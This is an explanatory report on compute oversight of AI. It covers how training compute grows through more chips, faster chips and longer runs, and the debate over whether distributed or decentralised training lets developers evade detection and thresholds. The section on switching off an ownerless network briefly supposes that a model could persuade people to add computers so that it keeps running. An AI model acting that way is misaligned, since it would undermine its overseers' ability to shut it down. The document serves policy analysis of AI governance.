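# Compute oversight when AI gains come from more chips rather than faster ones

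## How training compute grows and what overseers want to know

Compute oversight is the attempt to govern advanced AI through the computing power, or "compute", that developers use to build it. Most of the work of building a modern AI model is training, in which computers pass a very large body of text, images or other data through the model and adjust its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its outputs improve. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and the hardware that does it is expensive, bulky and uses a lot of electricity. Compute oversight is based on the fact that governments can find and count this hardware more easily than they can inspect an algorithm. How well it works depends partly on whether developers get their extra compute from faster chips or from more of them. A developer can double its compute with faster chips without adding machines,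 but if it uses more chips, it has to house them in one very large building or several smaller ones.

### Chips, clusters and the size of a run

AI chips are processors specialised for doing many multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally made for computer graphics) are the best known; Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the non-profit research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost about $34,000. Training a frontier model, one of the largest of its time, takes far more computation than one chip can do, so engineers network many thousands of chips into a cluster that works on a single job. A data centre is the building or campus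 that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second. Halving the number of bits a chip uses to store each number roughly doubles its speed. At the 16-bit precision common in training, an H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations per second.

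Since chips differ so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. An A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, counts for roughly a third of an H100. Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The unit hides whether compute comes from more chips or faster ones, which is the distinction that matters here. A million H100-equivalents may be a million H100s, 400,000 newer chips, or several million old ones.

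Four quantities fix the size of a run:

run compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give this as one of two ways to estimate the compute used to train a model. Utilisation is the share of its theoretical speed that a chip delivers in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for memory or for data from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives a typical figure of 30–50% for large training runs.

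Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, a 2025 model, with 5×10^26 FLOP. That is the largest run in Epoch's public summary, though newer undisclosed runs have very likely passed it. If a developer wanted to finish a run of that size in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, using chips of 10^15 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation, each chip would contribute 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6, or about 3.5×10^21 FLOP. The run would therefore need about 145,000 chips, or 290,000 if the chips were half as fast. More time also reduces the number of chips needed. Over nine months, about 54,000 of the original chips would be enough, while a site the size of Colossus 2 would finish in under ten days if it were used only for this run.

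Power draw also rises with the number of chips. Epoch AI multiplies the 700 watts of an H100 by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. By that estimate, 145,000 H100s draw about 200 megawatts. Matching their computing power with chips half as fast but of the same wattage would take twice as many chips and about 400 megawatts.

The other way to estimate a run's compute is from the model rather than the hardware. For the usual type of language model, total FLOP is about 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) × the amount of training data × the number of passes over it. Epoch AI prefers this method where the inputs are public, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the utilisation. Often the inputs for neither method are public. Even the estimates that Epoch labels "confident" have an error band of a factor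 of three either way, and its GPT-4 estimate, which relies on second-hand reporting, is in a class with a band of about thirty. A regulator enforcing a legal compute threshold would need much more accurate figures, and could get them only from the developer or the owner of the hardware.

### How much of the growth comes from more chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, nineteen researchers jointly made the case for compute oversight and gave evidence that AI grows by adding chips (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). They observed that the compute used to train notable models had doubled about every six months, while chip performance per dollar had doubled only every two to two and a half years. They attributed the difference to ever-larger clusters, funded by growing investment. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the length of training runs and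 measures chip performance per dollar, not the number of chips a run needs.

Epoch AI has since split the growth in training compute into growth in chip speed, chip count and training time. Its analysts took 63 models released from 2018 onwards, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and excluded fine-tuned versions of earlier models. They fitted an exponential trend to each factor and repeated the fit on 500 random resamplings of the models to see how much the results varied. Each factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its yearly growth multiple divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

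| Factor | Growth per year (median) | 10th–90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | about 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | about 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | about 33% |

The three medians multiply to about 3.6, a little below the 4.2-fold yearly growth that the same analysts measured directly. The analysts attribute the gap to missing data, since many developers disclose one quantity and not another. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilisation adds little, having risen about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with a figure for it. The ranking of the factors is less certain than the table suggests, because the ranges for chip count and training time overlap. Among the five largest models of each period, chip count accounts for 48% of growth, a larger share than in the full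 sample. Starting the series in 2017 instead raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6-fold a year.

Faster chips account for a larger share of the growth in a dataset that covers supercomputers instead of models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Chip count and speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, for a combined 2.5-fold. More chips therefore account for 50% of the hardware growth in the supercomputer data, compared with about 60% in Epoch's decomposition when training time is excluded. The leading system in January 2019 had 27,648 chips. The leader in March 2025, xAI's first Colossus, had 200,000, each several generations newer.

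Training time cannot keep growing for long. Developers commit to their methods, and most of their hardware, at the start of a run, so a very long run loses out to a rival that starts later with better ones. Suppose a developer has to finish by a given date and can choose when to start. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run of length L achieves an amount proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest at L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and performance per dollar 1.35-fold. That makes g about 1.4 and the longest sensible run about 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Frontier runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

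This model is simplified. In practice, chips arrive in generations, so waiting a month usually brings no improvement, and a developer keeps its chips after the run ends. Epoch acknowledges that it assumes smooth progress but doubts that this changes the result much. Competition probably matters more, since a company that trains for nine months also releases nine months later, so the limit is best treated as an upper bound.

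Once training runs stop getting longer, compute growth slows unless the other factors grow faster. To maintain growth through chip count alone, developers would have to increase the number of chips in a frontier run about 2.6-fold a year (1.69 × 1.53). Epoch AI says they could do this by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over more clusters.

Chips are still getting faster. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that performance per chip had grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. The gains come in jumps. In Epoch AI's sales data, performance per dollar was almost flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over, for an average gain of 49% a year. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has begun to ship. But one source of speed, shorter number formats, is nearly used up. Chip designers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI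 sees little or no room to go further.

Sales figures for the whole industry reflect both more chips and faster ones. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock of computing power grew faster than these sales for a while, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose 65% and their total computing power doubled, so additional chips contributed a factor of 1.65 and faster chips a factor of about 1.2. OpenAI, the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in units of power, went from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its electricity use tripled each year while its computing power quadrupled, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing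 the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Better hardware accounts for the difference, which is the smaller part of the growth.

The premise that AI gains come from more chips rather than faster ones is roughly half right. More chips are probably the largest single source of growth in training compute, but faster chips and longer runs together have contributed more. The premise should become more accurate as run length and number formats reach their limits. It is most accurate for developers that cannot buy the fastest chips, as in China, where Huawei makes up for slower processors by using more of them. If the total computing power of chips made worldwide grows 2.5-fold a year, and part of that growth comes from faster chips, then the number of chips made each year grows more slowly than that. Frontier runs therefore cannot keep increasing their chip counts 2.6-fold a year for long without taking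 an ever larger share of the world's supply.

### Why compute attracted regulators

More training compute has tended to produce more capable models fairly predictably, so a large training run is a rough early sign of a capable model. Sastry and colleagues argue that controlling how people use finished models is not enough to address the worst risks, because a copy of a trained model runs on comparatively few chips and anyone who steals or downloads it can hide it. Training is the stage at which a developer needs the most hardware for a single effort. Sastry and colleagues also name four properties that make hardware useful for oversight.

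Compute is *detectable*. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a leading AI cluster held tens of thousands of chips and drew dozens of megawatts, in a facility the size of several football fields that needed permits and a grid connection. Pilz and colleagues estimate that by March 2025 the leading cluster drew about 300 megawatts, so growth has made the biggest sites more conspicuous. A determined owner might still hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. Much of the later dispute is about a possibility Sastry and colleagues raise in a footnote, that compute might become harder to detect if developers learned to train across many data centres or on lower-quality hardware.

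Compute is also *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and while one person uses it nobody else can. Algorithms and data lack these properties once they are public. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Restricting access to chips is easier, but still hard. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total compute.

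Sastry and colleagues call compute quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, which nobody can do for the talent of a research team. They distinguish a cluster's capacity from the compute used to train a particular model. Capacity can be calculated from the chip inventory, but calculating a model's training compute also requires the utilisation and running time. They note that methods for measuring training compute are not yet fully standardised.

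The last property is a *concentrated supply chain*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. In early 2024, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. Chip design now looks less concentrated. By late 2025, Nvidia's chips made up about two-thirds of all AI computing capacity in use, although this figure comes from Epoch AI's broader measure, which includes Google's and Amazon's own designs. Google and Amazon also have their chips made at TSMC, so manufacturing remains a bottleneck. The main exception is Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6% of the chips in 2025.

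### Detecting, metering and licensing

"Overseeing compute" covers three different jobs, and a change in how developers train can make one harder while leaving another alone.

Overseers *detect* a training run or a site when they learn that it exists. Sites are easier to detect than runs, because a building full of chips looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Final training runs are also only part of what developers do with their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development, and that in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final runs.

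*Metering* a run means measuring how much compute it uses, which requires all four terms of the formula. An overseer can get the number and speed of the chips from sales records or an inspection, but has to get the time and utilisation from logs inside the data centre or from the developer. If the run moves between sites, someone also has to recognise the parts as one run before adding up their compute.

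To *license* is to require permission for a training run or a site. Timing matters as much as accuracy, because even a perfect measurement is useless for stopping a run that has already ended. Someone or something must also be able to refuse permission. This could be a government that controls chip exports, a cloud company that rents out the machines, or possibly a function built into the chips.

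Rules can apply to chips, sites, training runs or developers. Export controls apply to chips, as would the international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered both sites and runs. It required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, and to give notice of training above a set amount of compute. A rule can also apply to a developer, whatever hardware it uses and wherever that hardware is. Cloud companies help make such a rule workable when they check who their customers are, because most developers rent at least some of their chips.

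Whether a rule applies to sites or to training runs makes little difference when one company trains one model in one building. But if the developer in the example split its 145,000 chips evenly over ten sites, each site would hold 14,500 chips and draw about 20 megawatts. That is smaller than the 20,000-chip cluster that Sastry and colleagues used to illustrate a large AI supercomputer in 2024. A rule on sites would cover these only if its threshold were low enough to include sites of that size. A rule on runs would still cover all ten, provided that the regulator knew they were working together.

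## Four views on what reliance on more chips does to oversight

Observers disagree about how much it matters that a developer could split a training run across ten sites. Some think ten sites would be almost as easy to oversee as one, because the same company would own them and buy all the chips. Others think compute oversight fails once runs leave the single large site. A third group thinks it can still work, but only if regulators watch chips or companies instead of buildings. Several start-ups welcome the move away from single sites because they want AI that no one company controls. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "decentralised training" for two quite different arrangements.

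### Distributed and decentralised training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes separate names for two kinds of training. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run over several distant sites. In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers and no central body coordinates the work. The paper's examples are GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centres, and INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with outside contributors over the internet. Engineers have long used "distributed" for any training on more than one chip, a definition that now covers every large model, and policy writers often say "decentralised" when they mean a company linking its own data centres.

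The two arrangements use much the same technique. Each site or participant typically holds a copy of the model, trains it on its own share of the data and merges its changes with everyone else's. Conventional methods merge after every step, while low-communication methods let the copies train separately for many steps between merges. This can cut the traffic between them by a factor of about 500, which might make ordinary internet connections fast enough.

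The organisers of decentralised runs want to pool enough computers from small contributors to compete with the large companies. A company that distributes a run usually does so because it can't get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, who said that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest runs will need five gigawatts or more by 2030.

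Decentralisation is also a matter of degree. A network may still depend on one server that merges everyone's changes, or on an organisation that assigns the work and monitors the machines. A full peer-to-peer network has neither. Computers join without anyone's approval, participants check each other's work with cryptographic proofs, and the network reorganises itself when a machine drops out. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training project had achieved this by mid-2025, though Prime Intellect had made it a goal. A regulator can send the owner of a distributed run a questionnaire or an order to stop, but a fully decentralised run has no owner.

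### More chips make a run easier to see

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote Sastry and colleagues' paper, argued in March 2025 that fears about distributed training were overstated, as reported in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Their argument assumes, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) states, that scaling up takes growing amounts of compute and energy, both of them scarce, so regulators can follow the companies that are scaling by tracking those resources.

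Heim and Pilz add that ownership stays concentrated even when the chips are spread out. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the compute for a frontier model, even if they combine several locations, and building many small ones is still too expensive for almost anyone else. A government can therefore keep a short list of companies and track their chip purchases, wherever the chips end up. Some of these companies rent out their machines and already record how heavily each customer uses the chips and the network. If they shared that information through a government programme, a customer who split a training run among several of them would show up in the combined records.

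A developer might try to build in secret instead. Heim and Pilz think this unlikely because money, suitable sites and chips are scarce, and each data centre would still be too big to hide. Sites small enough to escape notice would need large amounts of fibre-optic cable to connect them, and laying cable is conspicuous construction work. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted in Transformer, said that Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to link its data centres. Future models will probably need about ten times as much compute, which would make secrecy even harder.

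Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI partly agrees. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), he writes that compute is easy to track both in a few massive data centres and in many smaller ones joined by dedicated fibre. But he adds that regulation stays relatively easy only as long as frontier training makes economic sense for no more than a handful of the biggest companies. He thinks decentralised training at frontier scale is technically feasible, but that its organisers are unlikely to gather enough compute this decade.

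The case is convincing on who *could* train a frontier model but weaker on who is doing so. Purchase records would show that a company has 145,000 chips at ten sites, but not whether they are being used for one training run or to serve customers in ten regions. The cloud company's logs can help settle this for rented chips, but when a developer owns its chips, the developer itself holds the best records.

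The point about fibre holds only if the sites have to exchange a lot of data, and Transformer acknowledges that reinforcement learning may be an exception. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Chips can generate attempts for a long time without exchanging updates, so this training may need neither very large sites nor new cable. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned that all this was highly uncertain. Reinforcement learning was already growing in importance. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reported that industry observers put post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, at 10–20% of a model's training compute, whereas the usual assumption had been about 1%.

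Heim and Pilz's argument also applies only to frontier training runs. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a model that takes 145,000 chips to train this year will take about 48,000 next year and 16,000 the year after. So even if frontier runs become easier to detect, it may also become easier to reach any given level of capability undetected.

### Dispersal removes what oversight relies on

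Kryś and colleagues agree that the largest companies will probably stay ahead, but they worry more about developers who want to avoid attention. Compute was attractive to regulators because chips needed very fast links to one another, so developers kept them in single large data centres. Low-communication methods reduce that need. A developer could rent chips from several cloud companies, keep each rental too small to trigger a report, and run them all as one job. Traffic between the parts might reveal the run, but they need to exchange data only occasionally (every 38 minutes in INTELLECT-1), and a developer could vary the timing to disguise the pattern. The obvious remedy, as Heim and Pilz say, is for cloud companies to share information, but Kryś and colleagues judge that work on customer checks and monitoring is too slow. They are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt such a run.

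*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 possible control mechanisms, calls the assumption of centralised, identifiable training sites "increasingly fragile". Ansari writes that if distributed training continues to scale, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs physically. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the individual parts of a low-communication run are indistinguishable from ordinary, non-AI computing. This goes beyond the evidence. Kryś and colleagues say only that developers could probably mask their traffic, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested how well monitoring software recognises deliberately disguised training.

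*Beyond Training* also extends the worry to inference, the running of a finished model. Networks such as Petals split a request among computers in different places. Many small deployments could together use as much compute as a large one without any of them being big enough to detect.

Dean Ball, an American policy writer and the Ball of Ball and Ramakrishnan, had made a broader case against compute thresholds in late 2024, in the Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He argued that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more small companies. If lawmakers raise it, it misses capable models, because developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. GPT-4 had a reported 1.8 trillion parameters in March 2023, and 18 months later models with 8 billion matched it on key benchmarks. OpenAI's o1 showed that a model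 could also improve by reasoning for longer when it answers, and a threshold on training compute does not count that reasoning.

Spread-out training adds a way around the rules. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made data centres check the identity of customers who rented enough compute to train a model above its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Ball pointed out that such a rule shows evaders how to avoid it, by dividing the run into pieces, perhaps only three or four, and keeping each facility's share below the threshold. He was not very worried about OpenAI or the other leading companies doing this. He also listed several unknowns, including whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chip. He expected progress in spread-out training mainly because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it, from large companies short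 of power to universities with a few hundred chips each and Chinese developers under export controls.

Most of Ball's argument would hold even if each developer trained its models in a single building. Cheaper compute, better algorithms and longer reasoning weaken a threshold wherever the chips are. Dispersal matters for the narrower claim that developers can evade a rule by splitting a run, and that claim depends on the rule applying to each facility separately.

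Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, objects to the whole idea of compute oversight. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that "AI" is a label for applications of computing, which depend on a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. In his view, governing AI therefore means governing that entire system, from chip production and cloud companies to the internet itself. No state has authority over all of it, and restrictions that broad would damage free expression and competition. Ansari reports that Mueller has since applied this argument to compute, which Mueller calls "just distributed computing", and concluded that nobody could govern compute in general without complete control over the networked machines that provide it. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position in the literature.

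In June 2026, after Anthropic called for the option to slow or pause frontier AI, Mueller's research group returned to the subject in the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause*. It quoted an earlier journal article, which argued that the major powers would not trust one another to stop and would not open their computing facilities to inspection. The article also argued that they could not force a large state to comply even if they detected a violation, and that a pause that did work would mean surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

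The political part of this argument doesn't depend on where the chips are, so it would apply equally if every country had a single enormous data centre. The technical part depends on whether AI hardware can be separated from general computing. Today it largely can, because frontier training uses specialised chips from a few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues recommend that rules leave out small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. Mueller's conclusion would follow if people could train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Decentralised training might eventually make that possible, but distributed training in a company's own data centres does not.

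### Oversight can move to the chip, the supply chain or the developer

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, asks what governments would have to do now to keep the option of stopping frontier development later. He considers an international agreement that bans training above a compute threshold. States would track the production of AI chips so that new ones go only to monitored data centres. They would also move existing chips there, except for clusters below a certain size, and verify that nobody uses the chips for prohibited training. They would restrict research that undermines the threshold, including work on distributed training.

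Barnett, too, focuses on training, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. He thinks tracking new chips, which come from a few factories, is considerably easier than finding chips that companies have already sold. His plan still centres oversight on large clusters, but it uses the supply chain to make sure chips end up in them. Under this plan, distributed training is a threat mainly because of the small clusters that remain unmonitored.

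He lists several responses if developers learn to combine those clusters. Governments could cap the memory in each unmonitored cluster. If that failed, they could lower the permitted cluster size, which would mean inspecting many more places. Internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, although a competent developer might disguise them. Intelligence agencies could search for secret runs directly. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), another MIRI paper, adds whistleblowers and forensic accounting, neither of which depends on the size or location of the buildings.

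Barnett measures success differently from Heim and Pilz, who are reassured that a few large companies own most of the relevant compute. Barnett agrees that large data centres hold the vast majority of it, but argues that the absolute amount outside monitoring is what matters, because even a tiny share of the total could be enough for a dangerous run. For example, by Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 have over four times the computing power needed for the 100-day run described earlier. This comparison leaves open whether anyone could make those chips work together.

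Barnett rates distributed training as difficult to reverse, but continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He cites estimates that this progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Near the upper end, tracking large numbers of chips would soon stop being useful. Tracking also depends on chip production staying concentrated, which Ansari warns governments cannot take for granted because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

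Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer. Their illustrative wording would apply a law to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The number and location of the developer's data centres would not matter. A regulator would also not have to decide what counts as training compute, which Ball and Ramakrishnan expect to become harder. They ask, for example, whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed. US law already regulates many financial firms in this way, because their products change quickly and the risk depends on how the whole firm behaves. A rule on developers can also cover risks unrelated to the size of a training run, such as weak protection of a dangerous algorithm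 against theft.

A company could try to get below the spending limit by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long treated related companies as one, for instance through the common-control tests in banking law. They also expect evasion to be obvious, since the United States has only five to ten frontier developers. They say they have no very good answer for a future in which developers well behind the frontier can build dangerous models, and suggest investing in society's defences.

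Distributed training hardly affects this proposal, because a company that trains at ten sites still has one set of accounts, but decentralised training could defeat it. If 10,000 people each contribute $100,000 worth of computing to a network with no owner, they have spent $1 billion together and none of them is anywhere near the limit. A spending rule also does little to find a developer that hides its accounts or works in another country. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly want governments and the public to learn more about frontier AI, and these gaps may be tolerable for that purpose. They are not tolerable for Barnett's purpose, which is to let rival states trust one another to stop.

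### Weaker central oversight as a benefit

Developers of decentralised AI worry that a few companies will control a technology everyone depends on. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long of the start-up Pluralis Research described its aim as an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned" competitor to the leading developers. Kryś and colleagues write that the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research similarly want to open up access to AI and counterbalance the largest companies. By their estimate, start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. Gensyn's *GPT@home* adds that researchers could share their work openly again once they no longer had to earn back enormous computing budgets.

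*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) describes a method for training AI on consumer hardware. It accepts Sastry and colleagues' account of why compute is such an effective means of governing AI, and presents decentralised training as a direct attack on that bottleneck.

Long developed the argument in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). He argues that free releases will not prevent an oligopoly, because companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will not give it away forever. He also argues that volunteers cannot supply enough compute. He therefore proposes giving contributors a share in the model in proportion to the compute they provide. To show what payment can achieve, he cites Bitcoin, whose miners drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, compared with 0.24 gigawatts for the 350,000 H100s that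 Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024.

The comparison shows that payment can attract a great deal of hardware, but Bitcoin machines do a different kind of calculation and can't train AI models. Centralized capacity has also grown, with OpenAI alone having 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

Long then argues that such networks would make AI safer overall. Everyone could see the data and methods behind a model, so it would be harder to plant hidden behaviour in it. Companies and states would have less reason to race one another if cooperation produced the best models, and small countries could own a share of a leading model instead of only renting access. The network would also store the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in scattered pieces. Assembling a full copy would cost at least as much as retraining the model, so nobody could privately strip out its safeguards.

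This last protection depends on a technical property that Long requires but does not yet say how to achieve. It also conflicts with the general aim of these projects, which Kryś and colleagues say is to produce open-source models, because anyone who downloads an open model can modify it. The claim about power also has a weakness, because if ownership depends on the compute contributed, the companies with the most chips can get the largest shares. Long acknowledges that bigger contributors would have more influence, but expects power to be less concentrated than it is now.

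Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good on balance, but they think some of its benefits are real. People and companies hold far more data than is public, including conversations, recordings from cars and security-camera footage, and are reluctant to hand it to an AI developer. Some training methods leave the data where it is and share only what the model learns from it. That could produce models better suited to local needs and let countries cooperate without sending data across borders. However, this benefit does not require giving up central control. Federated learning, an established way to train on private data, normally uses a central server, as Long notes.

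Advocates of oversight share some of these concerns. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power and threats to privacy among the risks of governing compute. They want safeguards against those risks, whereas Long would accept weaker control in exchange for wider ownership, and better measurements of training runs will not settle that disagreement.

### Switching off a network with no owner

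Long considers the "No-Off Problem" the most serious long-term risk of his own proposal. A few people can cut the power to a company's data centre, but a model on a decentralised network keeps working as long as enough computers to hold it remain online. To stop it, nearly all the participants would have to withdraw at about the same time, and others would have to refrain from taking their place. Participants would lose income by withdrawing, and they would lose more if the model were more capable. Long adds that a model able to influence people might persuade them to contribute more computers, even if it were not conscious and had no goals of its own.

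Outsiders might be able to sabotage a training run, depending on how the network checks its participants' work. In one design, each participant puts down a deposit and loses it if a spot check finds a false result. A government could join repeatedly, submit bad updates and accept the lost deposits until the run failed. This would not work if the network could verify every contribution efficiently and almost perfectly, and Long thinks the only option left might then be to disrupt the physical communication lines. Better protection against cheating therefore also makes the network harder to stop. Sabotaging training would also not affect a finished model that the network was already running.

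Kryś and colleagues compare this with the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody can recall those either, but running one on a large scale still requires specialised chips, usually in a data centre that the authorities can find. A true peer-to-peer network might remove that point of control, and Kryś and colleagues know of no clear solution. The problem does not arise in distributed training, where the company that coordinates the run can stop it.

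### The facts in dispute

None of these writers expects the leading companies to hide their largest runs, so they disagree less about distributed training than it first appears. They part over developers who want to avoid detection and over networks without an owner. Several questions of fact bear on both:

- How much do slow links between chips limit training? If frontier runs need fast links, a secret developer has to build either a very large site or conspicuous cable routes, as Heim and Pilz say.
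- How large have distributed and decentralised runs become? At the end of 2025, Sevilla put the largest decentralised runs at about a thousandth of the compute of frontier ones, but growing faster.
- Can many weaker chips do the work of fewer fast ones? This would make export controls on the best chips less effective, although the extra machines would take more power and space.
- Where are companies putting their data centres, and can governments find the smaller ones? Barnett's plan requires them to find far more than the dozen owners on Heim and Pilz's list.
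- Can anyone add up the compute of a split run? Ball's route around customer checks stays open only if each facility looks at its own share and nobody combines the figures.
- Do reporting and licensing rules apply to a site, a model or a developer? Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would matter less if existing laws already followed the company wherever it trains.
- Will controls built into chips and their networks work against an owner who wants to defeat them, and will they be ready while a few firms still make nearly all the chips?

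## How far slow links between chips limit training

Heim and Pilz's case against hidden training runs holds only if the chips in a frontier run need fast links. The required link speed depends on what the chips send one another and how often. Low-communication methods reduce this traffic but somewhat lower the model's quality.

### What chips send one another

A language model trains in steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text, usually several million tokens (words or pieces of words), through the model and compare its predictions with the real text. They then work backwards through the model to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and size of a useful change for every parameter, and apply the changes. When many chips share a step, each has only part of the gradient, and they have to combine the parts before any of them can continue.

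Engineers divide this work in four main ways. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) compares them by the traffic they cause. A large model has around a hundred layers, and each token goes through them in order. The numbers that one layer passes to the next are called its activations.

| Type of parallelism | What it divides | What the chips send | How often |
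|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The batch; each group of chips has a full copy of the model | Gradients, about two numbers per parameter for each copy | Once per step |
| Tensor | The multiplications inside a layer | Partial results | After every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline | The sequence of layers | Activations | Whenever a token moves on to the next group of layers |
| Expert | Sub-networks ("experts") within a layer, of which each token uses only a few | Activations | In every layer |

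Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange data most often, so engineers use it only over a system's fastest links, such as Nvidia's NVLink. The group of chips on those links is called a scale-up domain, which had 8 chips in H100 servers and has 72 in Nvidia's newer NVL72 racks. Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, but chips sit idle while the first pieces of a batch move through the pipeline and while the last pieces finish. With p groups of chips and a batch cut into m pieces, a simple schedule leaves chips idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. Eight groups would be idle 47% of the time with 8 pieces and 10% with 64. Newer schedules fill nearly all of this idle time with computations that can be delayed.

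Large runs combine these methods. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, was trained as 64 copies, each split into 8 pipeline stages of 8 chips, for a total of 4,096 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. This reduces traffic because each method's traffic grows with the number of ways it divides the work, while the number of chips is the product of all the divisions. A developer spreading a run over several sites would normally keep each copy of the model within one site, since the copies need to communicate with each other only once per step.

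### The limits inside one cluster

Even a single well-connected cluster can't grow forever. If a developer adds chips to a run of fixed length, each chip gets a smaller piece of every multiplication, and its arithmetic shrinks faster than the data it needs. For example, halving the sides of two square matrices cuts the arithmetic needed to multiply them eightfold but the data only fourfold. Beyond some point, the chips spend more time waiting for data than computing.

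Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated where that point lies for a three-month run on H100s. Because an empirical test would take millions of chips, they built a theoretical model and used it to find the best mix of the four methods at each size. Above about 2×10^28 FLOP, data movement slows each chip to less than 80% of the speed it could sustain alone. A developer could still train larger models by accepting lower efficiency. At about 2×10^31 FLOP, latency, the minimum time each operation takes however little data it involves, prevents any larger run from finishing in three months.

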